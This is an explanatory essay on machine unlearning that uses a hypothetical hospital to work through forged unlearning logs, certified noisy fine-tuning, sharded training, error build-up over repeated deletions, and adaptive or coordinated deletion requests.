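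Replacing one record in a large batch, as the hospital would, sometimes brought the error within a factor of ten of the normal variation. At other points in training, the error was nearly 100,000 times too large. The hospital would have to forge every batch that contained the record. Suliman and colleagues also found that an honest log from a different graphics card could be off by as much as 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who chose a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject it.

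Other researchers are working on stronger evidence. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions for proving that a particular training step can't be forged, though Suliman and colleagues say that its analysis covers only existing forging methods. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, with defences against two known forging attacks. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and has auditors test for statistical independence instead. If the model also remains useful, passing that test implies approximate unlearning.

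### When measured forgetting may be enough

A developer could reply that some data don't need a guarantee. If a language model read an ordinary public web page once, hundreds of thousands of steps ago, and strong attacks can't detect it, the remaining risk may be very small. Jagielski and colleagues support part of this argument, since they see no reason to expect different trends with stronger attacks. Thudi and colleagues also concede that an organisation might in practice be satisfied with a check that defeats all known attacks.

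*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the standard definition can be "overkill" even in simple cases, because it protects against the most knowledgeable attacker possible. The paper proposes a weaker definition based on what the system still stores after a deletion. Unlike measured forgetting, this definition still provides a formal guarantee, but against an attacker who can see less.

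The case for measured forgetting assumes that future attackers won't have much better methods or inside knowledge, such as the batch order, that the record resembles the ones researchers tested, and that exposure would do little harm. A developer who publishes a model's weights also can't withdraw them when someone invents a better attack. Jagielski and colleagues themselves say their measurements should not replace worst-case guarantees such as differential privacy.

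The hospital can't safely make these assumptions for the woman with the blood disorder, whose record is unusual and whose presence in the data is itself sensitive.

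## Can forgetting be turned into guaranteed removal?

A developer can turn forgetting into guaranteed removal by adding random noise to retain-set fine-tuning and limiting the size of each step. The noise hides which model the fine-tuning started from, and therefore whether that model was trained on the deleted data. This method reduces accuracy, takes extra computing time, and requires the developer to have kept the rest of the training data.

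### How noise hides a starting point

Suppose the hospital has two networks, one trained with the woman's record and one without it, whose weights are a distance Z apart. It then trains both further on the same 49,999 records in the same order. Without added noise, even a tiny gap left between their weights can reveal which starting network the hospital's final network came from.

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, calculated how quickly noise removes this clue. They assume that a training step never moves two models further apart, and that the developer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight after each step. After K steps, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two results is at most

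αZ² / (2Kσ²).

The proof splits the gap Z into K equal parts and uses the noise from each step to hide one part. If two models are a distance a apart, adding the noise once leaves a divergence of αa²/(2σ²). Because this grows with the square of the distance, hiding the gap in parts leaves a smaller total divergence than hiding it all at once. With α = 2, σ = 1 and Z = 10, a single step leaves a divergence of 100, while ten steps that each hide a distance of 1 leave a total of 10.

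This is a proven form of forgetting. In one pass over n records, the person whose record came first loses only 1/n as much privacy as the person whose record came last, even if the attacker knows the order of the records. But the developer has to keep the noise and the intermediate models secret.

### Losses with a single minimum

*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds an unlearning method on this result. The developer trains the model with noisy steps from the beginning, and when a deletion request arrives, replaces the record with another one and continues with the same kind of steps. The loss has to be smooth, with bounded gradients, and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount m.

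Under strong convexity, each step multiplies the gap between any two models by at most c = 1 − ηm, where η is the step size. The bound on the divergence then becomes αZ²c^(2K)/(2σ²). With α = 2 and Z = σ = 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after 22 steps if c = 0.9, compared with 100 steps if each step only keeps the gap from growing.

Unlearning also starts closer than retraining to a model trained without the record, because one record affects only one batch per epoch and later steps shrink its effect. In one example, there are 50,000 records in batches of 100, η = 0.01, m = 1, gradients have length at most 1, and weights stay within a ball of radius 1. After long training with the same noise, the models with and without the record are at most about 0.0002 apart, whereas two arbitrary models could be 2 apart. Shrinking a gap of 2 to 0.0002 would take about 920 steps, or nearly two epochs.

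In experiments, Chien and colleagues matched the accuracy of earlier gradient-based unlearning methods with 2% as many gradient computations when using small batches, and 10% as many when each step used all the data.

A logistic regression with weight decay can meet these conditions, so the hospital could use this method if its risk model were of that kind. But a deep network's loss has many minima, and gradient steps can move two nearby models towards different minima.

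### Clipping the steps

Koloskova and colleagues dropped the assumptions about the loss and instead limited how far a step can push two models apart. Their main method works as follows:

1. If the vector of all the weights is longer than C₀, scale it down to length C₀. This is called clipping.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch from the retain set and clip it to length C₁.
3. Take a step of size γ, with weight decay if desired.
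4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been T noisy steps, then fine-tune on the retain set without noise.

The last stage restores accuracy. It can't weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forget set.

After the first clipping, the original model and the retrained model are at most 2C₀ apart. At each later step, their gradients might point in opposite directions, but clipping means that this adds at most 2γC₁ to the gap. The noise therefore has to hide a total distance of at most 2C₀ + 2γC₁T, and each step's noise can hide an equal part of it. Without weight decay, (ε, δ)-unlearning needs a noise variance of

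σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The next table uses ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C₀ = 1, and sets γ to C₀/(C₁T), so the step size falls as the number of steps rises.

| Noisy steps (T) | σ at each step | Noise variance summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 414 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 414 |
| 10,000 | 0.204 | 414 |

Using more steps reduces the noise added at each step but doesn't change the total. The usual reason for spreading out the noise is to let training correct the model between steps. In this example, training can correct very little, because all the clipped gradients together can move the weights a distance of at most 1, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 20 on each weight. Most of the repair has to come from the noiseless fine-tuning afterwards.

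If the step size stays fixed, taking too many steps can increase the σ required. With C₀ = C₁ = 1 and γ = 0.01, the required σ is lowest at 100 steps, about 2.0, compared with about 3.5 at either 10 or 1,000 steps. Weight decay changes this calculation because it shrinks the existing gap at every step, so the effect of the starting point fades exponentially, but strong decay can also damage the model.

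### What the guarantee costs

Koloskova and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, with a network of about 4,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10, with one of about 20,000. They removed a random 10% of the data and aimed for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps. In one plotted CIFAR-10 run, the noisy phase reduced accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning overtook retraining after about one epoch.

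This table shows how many epochs each method needed on CIFAR-10. "Noise added once" means clipping the original model, adding all the noise at once and then fine-tuning.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Clipped noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Clipped noisy steps took 33% fewer epochs than retraining at the 30% target, 44% fewer at the 40% target and 23% fewer at the 50% target.

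The noise levels listed for these experiments also look too low for ε = 1. In one MNIST setting, the method took a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.01 and γC₁ = 0.01. The formula gives a σ of about 0.20, but the listed value is 0.028. The baseline that adds noise once used a larger σ, 0.097, for the same C₀, although it had a smaller gap to hide. Putting the listed values into the paper's bound gives an ε of about 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which rules out very few attacks. The savings in the table may therefore partly reflect a weaker guarantee.

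In a second experiment, Koloskova and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-18, pretrained on public images. They froze it and trained only a small three-layer network on top. Because the frozen part had not been trained on the private data, only the small network needed unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

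A model trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with a much looser target of ε = 50. Differentially private training has to add enough noise to hide the influence of any group of records that someone might later delete, and larger groups require more noise.

Noise also does more damage to larger networks, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At σ = 0.2, the noise added in one step has a length of about 28 in a network with 20,000 weights and over 400 in one with 4.36 million, while the clipped weight vector has a length of at most 1. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning didn't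 restore it.

### Relaxing the worst case

Dolgova and Stich argue that the guarantee limits how much time the method can save. The proof covers any two starting models that fit within the clipping limit, including one with random weights. Suppose noisy steps and fine-tuning from the original model fail to reach some target accuracy 5% of the time. With ε = 1, the same procedure from random weights can fail at most about 14% of the time, since e¹ × 5% is 13.6%. Starting from random weights and training on the retain set is a form of retraining, so if unlearning is fast and accurate, some form of retraining must be nearly as fast.

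The argument applies when the number of noisy steps doesn't depend on the starting model. Dolgova and Stich avoid it by requiring unlearning to hide only the difference between the original model and the retrained one, which are usually much closer together than two arbitrary models. They replace the clipping limit with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models, Δ(ρ), which the true distance exceeds with probability at most ρ.

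They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time while holding the others fixed. The noise on each weight is as strong as before, but each step disturbs only part of the network. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, the resulting model scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. The procedure took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

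The 0.85 minutes don't include the time needed to estimate Δ(ρ). Dolgova and Stich trained ten pairs of models, one model in each pair on all the data and the other without some of it, and measured how far apart the two ended up. For one deletion, retraining would take less compute than these 20 training runs, so the method saves compute only if the developer can reuse the estimate.

The guarantee also holds only if the estimate is right. An estimate based on deleting random patients might be too low for the woman with the rare blood disorder, whose record probably changed the network more than most. If the hospital finds that its estimate was too low, it can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning, but the new ε will be larger.

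*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) reduces the noise without weakening the guarantee. Many methods follow differential privacy and add enough noise for the dataset in which a single record has the most influence. Unlearning needs only enough noise for the retain set the developer has.

If half of a group of patients are 20 and half are 80, adding one patient can move the median age by 30 years. But if the ages of a hospital's retained patients are closely spaced around the middle, adding any one patient moves the median very little, so a little noise is enough to hide whether that patient was there. Differential privacy can't rely on so little noise, because it also has to protect the retained patients.

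A proof about exact numbers may also not apply to the rounded numbers in the released model. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a check on the finished model. When they applied it to four published unlearning programs, it changed some decisions about whether a model was fit for release. For repeated deletions, their method covers models that have a linear layer on top of a frozen network.

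### Where the targeting comes from

Koloskova and colleagues' method doesn't use the forget set at any step. The noise disturbs every weight equally, regardless of which patients' records shaped it. Training on the retain set then restores what the model can learn from those records. The influence of the woman's record disappears because hers is the only one the hospital leaves out when it trains again. The method therefore works even though ordinary further training can't be aimed at particular data.

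In the two-weight model, the original weights are (3, 2), and retraining without the deleted record gives (3, 0). Suppose the hospital adds noise to both models and then trains them on the retained record. The first weight returns to 3 in both models. This training doesn't change the second weight, so it stays at 2 plus noise in the original model and 0 plus noise in the retrained one.

If that noise has a standard deviation of 10, an attacker who accepts false alarms 10% of the time will detect the deleted record only 14% of the time. But the prediction for that record is now mostly noise, whereas a model retrained without noise would predict 0. This still meets the guarantee because the comparison is with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Weight decay would help by pulling the second weight towards 0 in both models.

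The proof works for any gradient that doesn't depend on the forget set, so the new training data don't have to come from the retain set. The hospital could train on next year's patients with clipping and noise, which would hide the woman's record just as well and give catastrophic forgetting a guarantee. But the noise would also erase much of what the network had learned from everyone else, and training on the new patients would restore only what could be learned again from their records. The hospital therefore needs the retain set to keep the network accurate.

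Some methods with guarantees do use the forget set. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) consider several organisations that train one model by passing it around. In one version of their method, the organisation that received the deletion request takes noisy steps that raise the loss on the forget set, while the others train as usual without noise. The amount of noise doesn't grow with the number of deleted records. The guarantee covers what the other organisations can observe.

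### Unlearning without the retained data

The hospital may no longer have the other 49,999 records, for example because it deletes all patient data once training ends. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study what a developer can do with only the trained model and the data to be deleted. They show that for some learning algorithms no method limited to these can work well, because two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same records are deleted.

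Their simplest example is a model with one threshold. Suppose it classifies patients as low or high risk by a test score from −10 to 10 and places the threshold halfway between the highest low-risk score and the lowest high-risk score. A high-risk patient with a score of −9 then asks for their data to be deleted.

| Low-risk scores | High-risk scores | Threshold | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
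| −10 | −9, −9 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| −10 | −9, 10 | −9.5 | 0 |

In both cases the developer sees a threshold of −9.5 and a request to delete a high-risk patient at −9. Any procedure that uses only this information must give the same answer in both cases, or random answers with the same probabilities.

This sets a lower limit on ε. Suppose the reference procedure, which starts from the retrained model, stays within 4 points of the right threshold 99% of the time. The ranges around the two right answers, −13.5 to −5.5 and −4 to 4, don't overlap, so the unlearned threshold must miss at least one of them at least half the time. The reference procedure misses that range only 1% of the time. By the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, 0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ, so if δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A more accurate reference procedure would raise this limit, to about 8.5 if it missed only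 once in 10,000 times.

A developer could avoid this limit by always returning the same model, but this would reduce accuracy. Hiding the deleted data conflicts with staying close to the retrained model. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, Radić and colleagues show that the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart. If the developer adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, then no finite ε holds for every dataset.

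Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, has the same problem. Suppose the hospital fits one weight per diagnosis, using a label of +1 for patients who came back and −1 for those who didn't. If a diagnosis has equally many of each, its weight is 0, however many patients there are. With a penalty of 1, deleting one patient who came back should change the weight to −1/2 if there was one patient of each kind, −1/4 if there were two of each, and −1/6 if there were three of each. A developer who has only the weight can't tell which of these is right. Storing the number of patients with each diagnosis would solve the problem, much as storing sums did for Cao and Yang.

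Radić and colleagues also calculate how much extra information a model must hold. They use a threshold model that puts its boundary at the lowest high-risk score. Let N be the number of possible scores, n the number of records and m the largest number of records that a request may delete, up to half the dataset. For a suitable random dataset, the ordinary model holds log(N/n) of information about its training data. A model that supports later deletion needs at least

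m [log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β)],

where β is an upper limit on how often unlearning may miss the right threshold, and h(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β).

With 1,000 records and 1,024,000 possible scores, N/n is 1,024, so the ordinary model holds 10 bits. If unlearning must always find the right threshold, the model needs at least 1,000 bits to handle requests of up to 100 records, and at least 5,000 bits, half of the information in the whole dataset, for requests of up to 500. Allowing unlearning to miss 10% of the time lowers the minimum for 100 records to about 853 bits. These minimums are large because deleting the patients nearest the boundary leaves another patient nearest to it, and which patient that is depends on the request. The ordinary model has discarded all of those patients' scores.

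These results don't rule out every method that works without the retain set. Some models may hold enough information for a developer to work out what retraining would give, and large networks memorise a lot of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a developer could use that memorised data for guaranteed unlearning. Until someone shows how, a hospital that wants to honour one patient's deletion request has a reason to keep the other patients' records.

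## What changes when deletion requests keep arriving?

When deletion requests keep arriving, an unlearning method has to stop errors from building up and handle people who choose what to delete after seeing earlier models. Training separate models on separate parts of the data prevents this buildup and limits the computation each request requires. Some methods for simpler models can handle arbitrarily long sequences of requests. Catastrophic forgetting can handle many requests with little computation, but nobody can tell when it has finished removing the influence of the data in any given request.

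Suppose the hospital receives a request every week for several years. Its procedure then has to meet four conditions:

- The cost of each request stays bounded, however many came before it.
- Errors don't build up from one removal to the next.
- A record that the hospital removed in the first week is still gone in the hundredth.
- The guarantee holds even if patients ask to leave because of what an earlier model revealed.

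### Forgetting many records at once

With ordinary forgetting, additional deletion requests require relatively little extra training, because all the deleted records fade at the same time. The ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests that a trace might take about 100 epochs to fade on a dataset of the hospital's size. If ten patients leave together, the hospital needs 100 epochs in total, not 1,000. A patient who leaves 20 epochs later extends the training by only 20 epochs. If the hospital trains its network continually anyway, the requests add no computing.

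But 100 epochs is only the point at which one attack's precision fell below 70%. The hospital can't tell any patient when the removal will be complete. The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, which *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) describes as typically a month.

Earlier deletions also may not last. If the hospital missed a copy of the woman's record, perhaps under an old patient number, forgetting has to start over each time the model trains on that copy. New data can have a similar effect. Some language models began to produce forgotten email addresses again after training on text that resembled those addresses.

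The hospital could speed up forgetting with a higher learning rate, but the damage to other knowledge adds up. If each round permanently destroyed 1% of what the network had learned from the remaining patients, only 37% would be left after 100 rounds. Amnesiac unlearning also does more damage as the hospital undoes more batches.

Adaptive requests make the waiting time harder to estimate. Patients are especially likely to ask for deletion after someone publishes an attack that identifies them, and the records easiest to identify also tend to fade most slowly. A waiting time measured on random records would therefore be too short for many who ask.

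### Sharded training

SISA avoids waiting by limiting how much of the system each record can influence. The method, described in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigns each record to one part of the data, called a shard. It then trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions by vote. With 20 shards, each of the hospital's models would learn from 2,500 patients. To delete the woman's record, the hospital would retrain one model on the other 2,499 patients in her shard and leave the other 19 models unchanged.

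This stops errors from building up, because neither the new model nor the others were trained on her record, so later requests can't bring it back. If the hospital handles each request as it arrives, the retraining also stays at about 2,500 records per request. Twenty requests would take about as much computation as one full retraining, whereas retraining the whole system after every request would take 20 times as much.

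The hospital could also collect requests and handle them in batches. A random request misses any given shard 95% of the time, so a batch of K requests affects 20(1 − 0.95^K) shards on average:

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain | Records to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 11,300 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 32,100 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 47,600 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 49,600 |

Beyond about 60 requests, a single full retraining would take almost the same time as sharded retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues give the general rule that sharding saves time on a batch of requests only if the batch contains fewer than three per shard. They cite an estimate that real requests amount to about a millionth of a dataset, so a large company might stay well below this limit.

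SISA saves more time by dividing each shard into slices. The developer trains on the first slice, saves the weights, adds the second slice, trains on both, and so on. A deletion requires retraining only from the last weights saved before the record's slice was added. For a single random request, this reduces the work by at most a third on average, since many records are in early slices. The hospital would also have to store 1,000 sets of weights if it used 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, as Bourtoule and colleagues did.

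The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five percentage points. On ImageNet, a single model had the right label among its top five guesses 92.9% of the time, and SISA averaged 16 points lower. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the gap to about 12 points. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, the top-five gap was less than one point. This works only if nobody will ask to delete the pretraining data.

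The accuracy gap was largest when each shard had few examples of each class. If 20 of the hospital's patients have the woman's disorder, each model's training data would include one of them on average, which is hardly enough to learn from.

Those 20 patients might also request deletion together, and the hospital would then have to retrain the models for about 13 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion into small shards, though they warn that this could make predictions less fair. If all 20 patients were in one shard, only one model would be trained on data about their disorder, and the other 19 could outvote it.

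### When errors build up

Most unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead of retraining part of it, and so each request inherits the error of the one before. Let e be the distance between the current model's weights and the weights that full retraining would give. A deletion moves that target by up to s. The update then shrinks the remaining distance to a fraction ρ of what it was, so the new error is at most

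e′ = ρ(e + s).

If s = 1 and the error starts at zero, it grows as follows:

| ρ | After 1 request | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | none |

The error's limit is ρs/(1 − ρ), at which each update removes as much error as the latest deletion adds. An update that removes even a small fixed share of the error therefore keeps it bounded over any number of requests, although the limit may be high. If the update removes none, the error grows with every request.

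Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, used this reasoning to build the first methods that handle arbitrarily long sequences of deletion requests without losing accuracy or becoming much slower. After each request, they continue gradient descent from the previous model on the current data for a fixed number of steps, I. They then add Gaussian noise to the weights and publish the result.

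The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. If m is the smallest curvature of the loss and M the largest, each step multiplies the distance to that minimum by at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m), so ρ = γ^I. The effect of one deletion is also small. If no record's gradient is longer than L, removing one of n records moves the minimum by at most 2L/(mn). Neel and colleagues double this figure to allow the dataset to shrink to half its original size. After every request, the error is then at most

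(4L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

This expression does not depend on the number of earlier requests. With 50,000 records, L = m = 1, γ = 0.9 and ten steps per request, the error never exceeds about 0.00004. The noise only has to hide this error, so a standard deviation of about 0.0004 is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Unlike SISA, adding this noise also limits what someone can learn by comparing the models from just before and just after a deletion.

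The hospital would keep the weights from before it added the noise and start the next update from those. Neel and colleagues also analyse a stricter version, which they call perfect unlearning, in which the developer keeps only the published weights, so each update also has to correct the previous round's noise. With 100 weights, γ = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that correction adds about 27 steps at the first request and 33 at the millionth.

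Not all earlier methods had this property. According to Neel and colleagues, the error of the method in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* grows in proportion to the number of updates.

Like Chien and colleagues' method, *Descent-to-Delete* doesn't cover deep networks, because nobody can show that ordinary training brings them closer to the retrained model by a fixed fraction. Ordinary forgetting lacks this guarantee too. A steady stream of requests would never leave much behind if every deleted record's trace halved each week, but the rate depends on the record and the learning rate, and the outlier's trace in the k-means example never shrinks. Noisy fine-tuning with clipping avoids the problem in deep networks because its guarantee holds for any starting model within the clipping limit, but the hospital would have to repeat the noise and the repair for every request.

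### How many records a model can lose

Even a method with a guarantee may have to add so much noise that the model becomes useless. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) therefore studied deletion capacity, the number of records a developer can delete before the model's performance on new data drops too far. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) describes it as the largest number of deletions possible once the developer has fixed ε, δ and a limit on the extra loss on new data.

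For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues gave a method that can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, where n is the number of records and d the number of weights. Differential privacy also provides unlearning, but in general it guarantees this for only about n/d^(1/2) deletions. With 50,000 records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constant factors, that is 5,000 deletions compared with 500.

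Later work removed the dependence on the number of weights. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves a capacity of at least the order of n√α for randomly chosen deletions, where α is the error the developer will tolerate. For α = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the data. The paper also describes the heavy memory and computing demands of Sekhari and colleagues' method, which has to store on the order of d² numbers (100 million for a model with 10,000 weights) and has a running time that grows with nd².

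A capacity measured on random deletions could overestimate the hospital's, since patients with a rare disorder may be more likely than others to request deletion. It also doesn't show what happens if the developer deletes the records one at a time and publishes a model after each deletion.

### Newton steps and published noise

Shang, Zou and colleagues studied repeated deletion requests in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (November 2026). They use Newton steps, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Close to the minimum, a Newton step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001, while a gradient step only multiplies the error by a fixed factor.

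They asked how many Newton steps each deletion needs if the developer deletes records one by one, up to a fixed share of the dataset, from a model with nearly as many weights as records. The answer depends on what the developer may store and what the guarantee covers:

| What the developer keeps | Guarantee for each published model | Guarantee for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | 1 step | 2 steps |
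| Only the published weights | 2 steps | 3 steps |

The right-hand column matters because an attacker may collect every model the hospital publishes. Together, the models could reveal much more than any one of them, even if each satisfies its own guarantee. If each model can multiply the attacker's odds that a person was in the data by up to e^0.1, or about 1.1, then 50 models could multiply them by up to e⁵, or about 148. Protecting a series of T models takes √T times as much noise in each for the same error, or about 17 times as much for 300 deletions. The extra Newton step makes the error small enough to compensate.

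Shang and colleagues also proved that the larger numbers in the table can't be reduced in general for their update rule and settings. They tested the method on logistic regression with 1,200 records and 300 deletions, keeping only the published weights and protecting the whole series. By the last deletion, the noise in the published weights had left the starting weights about 3,350 times as far from the retrained model's weights as the method allows. One Newton step reduced the distance to about 139 times the limit, and the final weights were at 0.03 times the limit. This last figure partly reflects the method's design, since it checks the error and continues until the error is small enough.

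In a separate test on data that are difficult for gradient descent, it needed about 125 times as much computation. Of 3,000 deletions, 14 needed extra work after the third Newton step.

The theory has limits that matter for the hospital. It covers convex losses and assumes Gaussian inputs. Its guarantees hold for nearly all, but not all, datasets drawn this way. It also assumes the order of deletions doesn't depend on the published models, and Shang and colleagues leave adaptive requests to future work.

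### Requests that depend on published models

Adaptive deletion requests, which depend on the model's outputs, can break a guarantee that holds perfectly for requests made without seeing the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) proved this for SISA, whose guarantee assumes that requests are independent of how the developer divided the data into shards. The model's predictions can reveal that division, so requests made in response to them may not be independent of it.

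The proof uses a simple system. Suppose the training data contain two copies of each of 900 records, and the developer distributes all 1,800 at random over three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for any record in its shard and a blank for any other. The majority vote is right if a record's two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 600 of the 900.

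Someone now asks the developer to delete both copies of those 600 records. The other 300 each have both copies in a single shard, so two of the three models return a blank and the vote is always wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide the data into new shards and get about 200 of the 300 right. Getting all 300 wrong is almost certain under SISA and almost impossible under retraining, so no useful ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

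Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA systems made of real neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this time with the shards' models public. Networks tend to be most confident on examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. The attacker then targeted half of the shards, requesting deletion of every image guessed to belong to them. If the system behaved like full retraining, the targeted models would be less accurate than the others half the time. SISA's results clearly differed from this on all three datasets.

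Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding the random choices. The developer uses differential privacy to publish only predictions that reveal very little about how the data were divided into shards. They prove that any guarantee for non-adaptive requests then also holds for adaptive ones, with somewhat weaker parameters. Differential privacy is used here to protect the division into shards, not the patients' data.

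The repair leaves some data unused and limits how many predictions the model can make before it must be retrained. The developer has to draw each shard independently, so a record can be in several shards or in none. With 20 shards and a 1-in-20 chance of joining each, about 36% of records would be in no shard and would contribute nothing to the model. Every prediction also uses up some of the privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer has to retrain everything. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and an ε of 0.01 per prediction, that happens after 27 predictions.

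Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants rarely give useful guarantees in practice. In their experiments, however, adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped their attack with little loss of accuracy, though a better attack might still work.

Some methods, including Neel and colleagues' basic ones, don't need this repair. Their updates are either deterministic or use only noise that the developer draws after the request arrives, so earlier models can't reveal anything about an update's random choices.

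### When even retraining reveals the record

Chourasia and Shah argue that even a model that exactly matches full retraining can reveal a deleted record, because other people's deletion requests may depend on that record.

Suppose a model is the sum of the records in a database, and the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The sums are −1 and 1. Suppose that when the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and when it is positive, everyone with a positive record does. In the first case only 2 remains, and in the second only −2. Someone who knows how people react and sees only the final sum can work out whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. Retraining from scratch gives the same sums, so it reveals just as much.

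In the hospital's case, an early model might expose the woman as a patient, and others in her support group might then ask the hospital to delete their records. If a later model did unusually badly on their disorder, someone might infer that those records had been deleted, even if the hospital had retrained the model without any of the group's data.

Chourasia and Shah prove that this can also happen under Gupta and colleagues' definition of adaptive unlearning. In their construction, an attacker who designs the earlier requests can identify a record deleted at step i with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% by the tenth step. An attacker with that much control is unusual, but the support group example only requires people to react predictably.

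They also object to developers keeping unpublished weights between updates. They construct an algorithm that satisfies (ε, 0)-unlearning at every release but stores information about a deleted record and reveals a little of it each time, until an observer can identify the record. This shows that the usual definition permits such leaks, but it doesn't show that every method with hidden weights has them. In Neel and colleagues' method, each later update shrinks what remains of a deleted record in the hidden weights. If ρ = 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original difference remains after ten more requests.

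A developer can also reduce the risk by storing less data. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* describes a linear classifier that does this through selective sampling, so an attacker has less to find and the developer has less to update after a deletion.

Chourasia and Shah propose a definition that forbids hidden states. It compares the unlearned model with any model produced without the deleted record or the requests that record influenced, rather than with the retrained model. They prove that meeting this definition under adaptive requests requires some privacy for the people whose data remains, because otherwise their reactions can reveal information about someone whose data was deleted.

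Differential privacy for the remaining records is also enough to extend a guarantee from non-adaptive to adaptive requests. If ε_dd limits the leak about deleted records, ε_dp limits the leak about current ones, and requesters have seen p earlier models, the total is at most

ε_dd + p·ε_dp.

With both values at 0.1, requests that depend on ten earlier models raise the limit from 0.1 to 1.1. The new limit is much weaker, but it still grows only with the number of models that requesters have seen.

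One way to handle repeated deletion requests is to run noisy gradient descent from the last published model. For convex losses, the number of steps needed for deletion depends on the shape of the loss and the ratio of ε_dp, the privacy bound for current records, to ε_dd, the bound for deleted records. It doesn't depend on how many records a request covers. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest and deleted records need ten times as much protection as current ones, 93 steps are enough for deletion, though keeping the model accurate can take more.

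### Patients who act together

A system can carry out every deletion request correctly and still become much worse. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) examines how much damage requesters could do if they tried, with full retraining as the unlearning method. It compares adaptive requesters with those who decide everything in advance. It also compares collective requesters, who know the whole training set, with individuals who know only their own data and the model.

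In the theoretical setting, the population consists of groups, and the model classifies a group correctly as long as at least one of its records remains. Requesters can therefore do damage only by deleting every record of a group. Suppose there are two groups of about the same size and requesters can delete about half the data. Requesters who act together pick the smaller group and succeed about three-quarters of the time. Individuals have to guess which group is smaller and succeed only half the time. Acting together makes the expected damage 1.5 times as large.

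Adaptivity makes less difference in this setting. In the best example found, adaptive individuals did 1.064 times as much damage as non-adaptive ones. A collective requester with unlimited computing power gains nothing from adaptivity, because it can work out the best set of deletions from the start.

Their experiments used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 25,000 images, from which they deleted 9,000 in batches of 1,000. Some requesters chose images by their Shapley value, an estimate of how much each image contributes to the model's accuracy. These are the averages over four runs:

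| How requesters chose the images | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, calculated once | 81.6% |
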